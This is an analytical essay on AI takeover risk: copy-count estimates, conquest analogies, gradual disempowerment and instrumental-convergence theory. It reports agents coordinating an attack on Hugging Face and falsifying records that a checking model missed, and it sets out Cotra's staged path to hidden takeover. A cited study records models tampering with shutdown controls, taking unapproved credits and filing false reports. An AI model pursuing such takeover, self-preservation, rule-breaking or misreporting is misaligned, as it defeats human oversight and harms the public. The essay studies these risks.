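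### What each explanation implies for AI

Pinker doubts that AI will want to dominate anyone, but his explanation of human dominance supports the pessimists better than any other. If people beat other animals by inventing new attacks faster than the animals could evolve defences, then a faster inventor might beat people. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. This doesn't mean that an AI would think ten million times faster, because it may need many more steps for each thought. Humans, unlike other animals, can also invent countermeasures quickly, so an AI's advantage over us would be smaller than ours over animals, though it could still be large.

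The importance of cumulative culture offers only limited reassurance about AI. Even if no individual is smart enough to get far alone, an AI can start with the written record of human culture, which puts it closer to Amundsen after his lessons than to Franklin's helpless crew. That record includes descriptions of Inuit clothing, along with most of what people have published about chemistry, persuasion and war. But it leaves out knowledge that nobody wrote down. The Polar Inuit remembered kayaks but couldn't build one, and much factory and laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching each other. An AI would need to get this knowledge from workers or recordings, or rediscover it by experiment.

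Starting with our culture also only brings an AI level with us, so any lead would have to come from how it adds to that culture. Computers can copy a trained model exactly, so its knowledge doesn't have to be lost when an older generation dies, as the Polar Inuit's was. Developers can run thousands of copies with the skills it learned in training. However, what one copy discovers while working doesn't automatically reach the others. Somebody has to retrain them, or the copies have to pass on notes.

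Large numbers may help AI systems less than they helped people. In Henrich's model, a big population improves its skills because people's copies of a skill vary, and some turn out better than the original. A million identical AI systems have almost no such variation, so adding more of them does very little. They can divide up a job or try a million different experiments, but they might all miss the same idea. Developers can add variety by training systems differently, though this gives up some of the benefit of exact copying.

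If cooperation made humans dominant, the important question is whether AI systems could organise themselves better than people do. Copies of one system might trust each other easily if they all wanted the same change in the world, but they would have less reason to if each mainly wanted to keep itself running. Carlsmith observes that even the most powerful human organisations depend on human abilities and, in important ways, follow human values. An organisation made up entirely of AI systems wouldn't have to depend on human abilities or follow human values.

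Humans currently control governments, companies and armies, which makes a sudden AI takeover look harder than the comparison with gorillas suggests. But these institutions also make gradual disempowerment look easier, because people transfer some power each time they give an AI system a position in them, without the system having to outsmart anyone.

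## Whether an AI could take control from people who resist

Gorillas couldn't defend themselves against humans because they didn't foresee the threat, but humans can see more capable AI coming. Humans also own the chips and power stations it runs on, and can use other AI systems to watch it. These advantages would be very hard for one AI to overcome alone. Large numbers of AI systems that already did much of the world's work would find it easier, and they might not need to if people gradually handed over control.

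### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines an AI that can do anything a skilled person could do while working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains one can then run a huge number of copies.

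He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is

10¹⁶ / (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million years

or about 300 million copies working for a year each. That's around 6% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the computers needed a full year, they could run about 317 million copies at a time. If they finished in three months, they must be four times as powerful and could run about 1.3 billion.

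The inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. Using her figure for that input alone would cut the number of copies from 317 million to 32 million. But he chose his numbers to fit AI arriving around 2036, and he says that using all of her central assumptions would give more than 317 million copies.

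Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a newer estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 30 to 300 million people, so his estimate overlaps with the earlier one.

But numbers don't bring power by themselves. India has about four times as many people as the United States but can't give it orders. The copies would start without money or weapons, on computers that somebody else could switch off. Karnofsky answers that they would first get a "headquarters", property where they could operate safely. They might pay or threaten people into renting it for them, make a deal with a government, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. From there they could earn money,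 buy more computers and develop weapons.

His argument is most convincing if AI systems all over the world cooperate, including the ones people rely on for help. If only one in a thousand joined in, the rest could help people find the headquarters.

### Speed, coordination and persuasion

An AI working at 50 times human speed could do 100 days of work in a weekend. If it were attacking computer systems, it could use all of that time, and the defenders might not notice anything until Monday. Its speed would help much less with building a factory. Amodei warns that the physical world and other people's software may respond slowly.

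Coordination could be a bigger advantage. Human plots often fail because one of the plotters loses his nerve or talks to the police. Karnofsky compares AI systems with rebels who avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to win together. Copies of one model are much more alike than human rebels are, so if one copy would join a plot, most of them probably would. This similarity also helps defenders, because developers can offer one copy a fake chance to rebel and learn how millions of others would behave. The test only works if the copy can't tell that it's a test, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that can distinguish testing from real use.

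AI has already beaten debate champions and professional canvassers at persuasion, but persuading people to donate to charity is much easier than persuading a general to surrender. An AI might not need to do anything that difficult, because it could find people who would help it for ordinary reasons, such as money, fear or the wish to defeat a rival.

### A few hundred Spaniards

The Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru took over empires with help of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, cites these conquests as evidence that a small force with a moderate advantage can win very quickly. He stresses that he isn't a historian.

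*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire. He landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés went there as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the city rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that won. They later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too.

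Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, just 168 soldiers, when he reached the larger Inca empire in 1532. He promised peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting, and issued orders through him for months. He then allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppets. The Spaniards needed another 40 years to crush all resistance.

Disease helped the Spanish in both places. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, but most Spaniards had caught it as children and were immune. Smallpox also killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitláhuac, within about three months of his taking power. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led two other sons to fight a civil war. Pizarro arrived just after one of them had won.

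After readers raised the role of disease, Kokotajlo limited his claim about such conquests to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped this caveat after reading three long history books. The best evidence for dropping it is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, his enemies sometimes had more cannons, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he wanted to control ports, not whole empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. The caveat still seems right for Mexico and Peru.

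Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures, but that some were spectacular. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached safety. Florida had no emperor to kidnap and no empire full of resentful subjects. The Spaniards did best where they could take over a system that already directed millions of people. Modern governments and companies are systems of that kind, and an AI might already be working inside them.

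Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins and ends up under their control. That is more plausible than robots fighting all of humanity. However, Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs is an imperfect comparison, because the Aztecs had never seen Spaniards before, whereas people already know about AI and could cut off its electricity.

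### What an AI would have to overcome

Even a victorious AI would need working chips and electricity. Chips break, power stations need repairs, and making advanced chips takes machines and materials from many countries. An AI that killed the people who do this work before it had robots to replace them would soon stop running. It would have to wait for the robots or keep people working, as the Spaniards did with the people they conquered.

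It would also have to avoid failing. If people caught an AI trying to take over, they could shut it down and improve their defences. This is a reason for it to wait, but developers keep replacing their models with better ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 10% chance of success today. In a year it would have a 60% chance, but there's only a 10% chance that it will still be running by then. Waiting gives it a

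0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%

chance, so it does better to try now, even though it will probably fail and alert everyone. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals could afford to be more patient.

How much these warnings help depends on what people do with them. If every attempt has a 5% chance and nobody learns anything, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

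If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total chance that one succeeds never rises above about 10%, however many attempts there are. But AI would also improve between attempts, which could cancel out what people had learned. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because revolutions can go from calm to open fighting very quickly.

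Rival AI systems might also stop a takeover. If several companies had equally capable systems, the first to rebel would face all the others. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the others preferred to join the rebellion. Even systems with incompatible goals could agree to defeat humans and divide what they won. Similarly, Spain conquered Peru even though Pizarro's men fought a war among themselves during the conquest.

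The best defence is probably AI that people can trust. If there were a thousand trustworthy systems for every rogue one, making all of them more intelligent wouldn't obviously help the rogue. But it's hard to know which ones are trustworthy. A thousand copies of one model might share a flaw, so they don't provide a thousand independent checks.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

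OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a very hard cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this figure, which came from METR, and that people had previously thought only one or two agents were involved.

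Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those that had been in contact for some hours when it began soon took part.

The attack is strong evidence that AI systems can organise themselves without human help. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tests so that the group could learn something. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an agent that passed its work to a new agent when its computing budget was running out. A limit on how long one agent can work therefore doesn't limit how long a group can pursue a project. But these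 agents came from one developer and had the same goal, so they don't show that rival companies' systems would cooperate. They also sometimes duplicated each other's work and argued.

The agents came nowhere near controlling anything comparable to a country. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems and used a third party's hacked cloud server, but they gained no army, factory or power station. On 12 July many of their runs ended, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. By then the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and they had spent days trying to get round a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

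Defending with AI was also difficult. METR's investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained records that agents had falsified. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing, did the checking and missed some of the falsified records. METR thinks this was mostly because the records were so complicated. The falsifications METR found were small trials aimed at the scorer rather than at humans, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

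OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any removal important to the conclusions is noted there. The period covered ended on 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents got further into its systems after that.

Ajeya Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used, was one of the investigators. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she envisions, agents first establish a lasting, hidden presence inside an AI company. They weaken the systems that should detect them and recruit newer models. The company hands them more and more of its work, until they control its operations and the AI it builds. By then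 governments and armies might depend on that AI. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. She notes that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

Her essay is a good reason to take the first steps from an incident to a catastrophe seriously, but the July attack provides little evidence about the last ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step needs separate evidence. The attack showed that agents can act together against their developer's wishes and harm another company, but not that they could survive a determined effort to remove them or that an army would obey them.

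### How much the other evidence from 2026 adds

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, besides the July attack, METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Cotra considers the July attack far more severe than any publicly documented case before it, so the other incidents are evidence that such behaviour is common rather than that AI is close to taking control.

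The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February, five months before the attack. It found that abilities that could undermine human control had improved in tests, but that the evidence was too weak to predict how they would develop. According to Computer Weekly, it concluded that AI systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that, according to the report, AI systems could do so if they learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. In July, agents evaded oversight and carried out plans for several days, far less than a takeover would require.

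In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also judged current abilities insufficient, but it cites the international report for this, so its judgment isn't very independent. It singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has advanced abilities for attacking computer systems, as a model researchers should keep monitoring. Breaking into computers would help an AI get money and information, but people can disconnect machines or operate some by hand.

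*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for loss of control as showing "weak plausibility". It attributes this rating to immature tests and warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. Most of the evidence from 2026 should be read the same way. Today's AI almost certainly couldn't take control from people who resisted, but we can't infer much from this about far more capable AI that people depend on far more.

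### Losing control without a fight

Most human defences depend on somebody noticing an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control gradually, without any attack, and that the loss could be permanent.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also depend on people's work, which is easier to overlook. Thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas help supply a cup of coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers have money because somebody needs their labour. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that income would stop going to workers.

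People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI makes the economy ten times larger, but labour now earns only 5% of the total, or 50 units. The government taxes the other 950 units at 10% and gives the proceeds to the workers:

50 + 0.1 × 950 = 145 units

If people's income more than doubled but their share of the economy fell from 60% to 14.5%, companies would have much less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

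The same thing could happen to governments. A state funded by its citizens' taxes benefits from keeping them healthy, educated and productive, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey. A state funded by taxes on AI companies that used machines as police could ignore both strikes and protests. Countries funded by oil are a partial precedent. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money, though Norway still depends on its citizens to run the country.

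Competition already pushes companies and countries to delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the winners to spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop. Young people will also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, so human workers may become worse at their jobs before AI has fully taken over.

Most of the obstacles to a sudden takeover therefore offer little protection against gradual disempowerment.

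| Obstacle | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical supply | AI must seize it or make people provide it | People provide it for profit |
| Shutdown | One failed attempt could end the threat | Switching AI off would ruin those who depend on it |
| Rival AI systems | They might fight the rebel | Competition makes people delegate faster |
| Defenders with AI | They can look for an attack | There is no attack to find |

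In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which this process ends in extinction. Robots gain legal rights, earn wages, vote and become the main consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve, although nobody set out to kill them. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction. The scenario depends heavily on people giving robots property and votes, which people could refuse to do.

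Losing jobs to AI wouldn't by itself give AI control. If humans owned all the machines, they would still receive all the income, even if nearly all of it went to a few thousand people. That could lead to a tyranny run by humans. To gain control, AI would have to own the wealth or make the owners' decisions for them. Kulveit and colleagues think humans may be unable to supervise AI's work because it will be too fast and complex. A shareholder who can't judge anything an AI manager does has little control over the company, even if she can legally dismiss it. She would keep some control as long as she could compare its results with another manager's and switch.

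*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a real weakness, because mass unemployment could cause riots, a financial crisis or a popular ban on AI, any of which might halt the process while people still had votes and useful skills. But resisting becomes harder as people depend more on AI. Banning AI managers today would barely affect a country, but after relying on them for thirty years, it might have nobody left who knew how to manage a power grid.

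## Whether an AI would seek control

An AI that could take control from people might not try to. The main reason to think it would is instrumental convergence, the claim that things like resources help with almost any goal. The claim is mostly right, but we can't use it alone to predict what an AI will do, because an AI may pass up something useful when it also cares about other things. In tests, current models sometimes break rules to finish a task, but there is little sign that they seek power for anything beyond the task.

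### Red things and cubes

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that rational agents with different goals would share some subgoals, such as self-preservation, because these make them more likely to achieve their goals later (as summarised in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). Nick Bostrom generalised the claim in 2012. He defined a convergent instrumental goal as one that, if reached, makes an agent more likely to get what it ultimately wants, for many possible final goals and in many situations (quoted by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025). Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals.

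The usual examples of instrumental goals are staying alive, gathering resources and information, becoming smarter and keeping options open. Another is protecting one's final goals. If someone changes an AI that wants more paperclips into one that wants fewer, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the original AI has a reason to prevent the change.

Grace imagines two agents, one that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, because everything could be a red cube, but the agents can still compete for energy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 objects and 100 units of energy, and that painting an object or cutting it into a cube takes one unit. Either agent could finish its project with all the energy, but would finish only half with an equal share. Each would therefore do better by taking the other's energy.

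People need energy too, so an AI could come into conflict with us in the same way. The severity of the conflict depends on how much the AI's goal requires. If its goal is to paint three objects by this evening, it can leave the other 97 units alone. Grace notes that an agent may have little reason to control everything if its goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

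*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward in each, and always takes the actions that earn it the most reward. The paper examines which actions are best for most of the ways rewards could be assigned to the states.

In a very small example, an agent can switch itself off, in which case it stays off forever, or stay on and settle in room A or room B. Suppose the three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3 to it, in some order. There are six possible orders:

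| Value of being off | Value of room A | Value of room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two of the three final states. With 99 rooms, switching off would be best in only one case in 100. The theorems generalise this to any set of rewards. Across all the ways of swapping the rewards between states, the option with more final states is best in at least as many cases as the one with fewer, provided certain symmetries hold.

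Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they measure by how well the agent can do on average across many possible rewards. If the value of each final state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two rooms can expect 2/3, and with n rooms it can expect

n / (n + 1)

Staying switched on gives the agent more power, and most possible reward functions favour it. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over" but a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

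The shutdown result is about agents that care about their long-run average reward. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no use for options it could take up later. The move that gives more power also isn't always the best one. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one move leads directly to two final states. Another leads to a third state and, by a detour, to the same two. The move with the detour gives more power, 3/4 instead of 2/3, but is best for only a third of the possible rewards.

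A bigger limitation is that trained systems rarely act optimally. Alexander Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and Turner has since called the focus on optimal behaviour "misleading as an alignment frame" on his website. He and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that the important property is instead whether changing a decision procedure's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. According to Turner's website, this covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome and some systems trained by reward.

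Suppose the agent in the table picks at random among the states worth at least 2. If being off is worth 2 or 3, it stays on half the time. If being off is worth 1, it always stays on. So even an agent that settles for good enough is never more likely to switch off than to stay on, and is sometimes more likely to stay on.

But both papers count possible goals, and developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. If their training reliably produces one of the two rows in which the AI accepts being switched off, it doesn't matter much that the AI stays on in the other four of the six.

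### Why power can't always be ranked

Tarsney gives a more general version of the argument that doesn't depend on how reinforcement learning works. He imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He counts one situation as giving the agent more power than another if the agent can do everything there that it could do in the other, and more. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the situation with more power. If that situation improves the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

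This supports several of the usual examples. An AI that stays on can still do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being off, so it loses nothing by staying on. It can also ignore free information and act as it would have anyway.

But real choices usually involve giving something up. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an AI can have one of two abilities. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8.3%.

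| AI's goal | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

An easy-to-please AI wants the veto, while a hard-to-please one wants the boost. Neither ability simply gives more power than the other, so we can't predict which an AI will choose if we don't know its goals. This uncertainty gives us no reason to think the AI would be harmless, since both abilities are kinds of power.

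Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is different because it includes every other kind of power. It gives both AIs a 100% chance of a good outcome, so neither would prefer anything else. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of complete control than about one choosing between small advantages.

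Even so, an AI that would like absolute power might not think that trying to take it is worth the risk. Suppose each AI already has the boost and would consider the outcome of a failed attempt worthless. The hard-to-please AI has a 25% chance of a good outcome if it does nothing, so it should try to take control whenever its chance of success is above 25%. The easy-to-please AI should try only if its chance of success is above 92%. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer AIs whose goals are easy to satisfy, and to avoid leaving an AI with nothing to lose.

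In a world with many powerful people and AI systems, no single system could realistically gain anything like absolute power, and trying to would be dangerous. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little about AI in such a world from instrumental convergence. We would learn more from it if hundreds of millions of AI copies could take control together, as Karnofsky imagines. The argument that AI would seek control is therefore strongest where an attempt would be most likely to succeed.

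Tarsney also points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any toppings the others suggested, they all have complete power over the pizza. They compete for power when they want different toppings and won't give way. People probably wouldn't give way to an AI that wanted to use all the world's energy for painting.

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals. They might predictably dislike seeking power, or have goals close enough to ours that their power would do no harm. But he adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

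### Would it rob the bank?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his own goals, for example, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Pessimists need an even stronger claim, that a wide range of AIs would pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

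*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that self-preservation may help an agent with one of its goals without helping with all its goals taken together. For example, a soldier who wants to see his children again has a reason to stay alive, but he may have to risk his life if he also wants to protect his country.

Thorstad doubts that the theorems of Turner and colleagues close the gap. An AI that avoids being switched off isn't necessarily trying to disempower anyone, and one that seeks power in their sense might want it for a purpose such as saving the whales. He also shows that the result of the count is easy to change. Suppose a developer replaces the single "off" state in the earlier example with eight states in which the AI counts sheep and can never do anything else. If the AI can move freely among them, one of these harmless states is now the best place to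 end up for 80% of the possible rewards. A sensible AI would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

Thorstad's other objection is that some ways of swapping an agent's values were very unlikely to happen. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. This is a convincing reply to anyone who treats the share of possible goals that are of a certain kind as the probability that an AI will have a goal of that kind. To estimate that probability, we need to know how the AI is trained.

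The gap can be closed with further assumptions. Leaving out complications, an AI that weighs up everything it cares about will try to take control if

chance of success × gain from control > chance of failure × cost of failure + how much it minds taking control from people

The last term is large for Thorstad, so he doesn't rob the bank. An AI might be dangerous because that term is far too small, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, or because the gain is enormous, which he calls rapid swamping. Suppose an AI minds disempowering humanity as much as it would mind losing a trillion paperclips. It might behave well while it runs one factory, but not once it could have a galaxy. A limit on how many paperclips it wants would prevent this, as would a rule that it won't break for any gain.

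Thorstad thinks training is unlikely to produce an AI with badly wrong values. Known failures mostly come from simple systems, such as one that learned to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people value, but much weaker evidence about how a model would act, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that the attack was unethical.

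Thorstad is right that instrumental convergence isn't enough by itself to show that an AI would seek control. But an AI could care more about people than he suggests and still take control. It could let people live and still get almost everything it wants, whereas leaving them in charge of the future could mean losing nearly all of it. An AI with a slight concern for us might therefore take control and then look after us. It might even take control to protect us. Thorstad's strongest claim requires the result to be catastrophic, so some doubts about it are reasons to raise P(good if lost) without changing P(lost), the chance that humans lose control.

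### How much of an agent?

All these arguments assume that the AI consistently pursues its goals. Grace objects that systems do this to different degrees. Her examples range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68°F. Only a system near the far end of this scale would have much interest in controlling the world.

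A system can also be useful without being strongly goal-directed. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it's in the hallway. It could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to make houses tidier, and none of its reflexes would lead it to improve itself. Similarly, an AI might make plans to increase Walmart's profits, as a manager would, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains.

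Grace expects markets to favour such bounded systems to some extent. Customers want an AI that can work out how to achieve an objective without causing expensive trouble along the way. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to those who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. But some of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers, so she expects companies to build systems that are more like agents than would be best for society.

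One future she described in 2022, in which most demand was for systems that turn one kind of input into another, looks less likely now that companies sell AI that carries out long tasks. The future with the Walmart manager still looks plausible. But customers can only punish trouble they notice, so they would favour an AI that followed rules only until it could win by breaking them just as much as one that cared about the rules.

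### What current models do

Early experiments on shutdown produced alarming results that were hard to interpret. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reviews several. In one, models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on simple maths problems, but a follow-up found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. A model told to finish the problems may not know that an order to shut down takes priority. In another experiment, models resorted to extortion in stories about a fictional company, including some stories in which they were threatened with replacement. The models may have been acting out the role that the story seemed to give them.

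Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Each job had eight versions, and in most of them the shortcut was against the rules. For instance, a model could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval, or keep its machine running by tampering with the shutdown controls. Each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

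The models took such shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Blocking the official route made the biggest difference, raising the number from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, the models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was no longer useful.

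The models did respond to what was useful, as instrumental convergence predicts, but they were mostly trying to finish the jobs people had given them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent plans against users' wishes. When a job was 500 credits short and the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and openly reported that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

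Some final reports were false. Gemini Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", and Gemini Pro wrote that it had left the shutdown controls alone when it had changed them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues rightly say that the mismatch doesn't prove an intent to deceive, but these reports would mislead a supervisor either way.

In a follow-up where the official route was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either of two simple precautions, reminding the models of the policy or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck, reduced this to 4 of 18. That is a large improvement, but the rate would still be far too high for an AI in charge of anything important.

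Critics can still object that the tests themselves prompt the behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 runs that a model suspected it was being tested, but a model might suspect this without writing it down. They also deliberately blocked the official route. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't by itself show that a model has any motive to preserve itself. It also cites a 2023 study in which larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, though the models were answering questionnaires.

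The objection is a good reason not to treat 5.1% as the rate at which models break rules in ordinary use. It's a weaker reason to dismiss the behaviour, because real jobs also involve obstacles and unclear instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, and many of them had impossible tasks, but nobody had designed that test to tempt them into attacking a company. People can't switch off an AI that has disabled its off switch, even if it did so to finish a task rather than to survive.

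These jobs were also short, and a little extra money or computing time was enough to finish them. Covering a budget shortfall, for example, took 500 credits. An AI told to make its company the largest in the world, and equally willing to take what it needed, would have a use for far more.

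## Whether not knowing an AI's values makes a good outcome improbable

Pessimists think a good future would be extremely improbable if humans lost control to a superintelligence whose values nobody knew. They argue that an AI could have vastly many different goals, and only a few of them would be good for us. By the principle of indifference, each goal should get the same probability, so the AI would almost certainly have bad goals. But that principle is too unreliable to support such a confident conclusion. How people trained the AI and how it came to power are much better evidence about its values than the number of goals it could have had.

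### Few good goals among many

If the orthogonality thesis of Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is right, we can't rule out strange goals just because an AI is clever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions fully describe an AI's goal. The questions might include whether it cares if minds are conscious and whether it cares what people want. If only one set of answers leads to a good future, the chance of getting it at random is

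1 / 2²⁰ ≈ 1 / 1,000,000

With 100 questions, it would be about one in 10³⁰.

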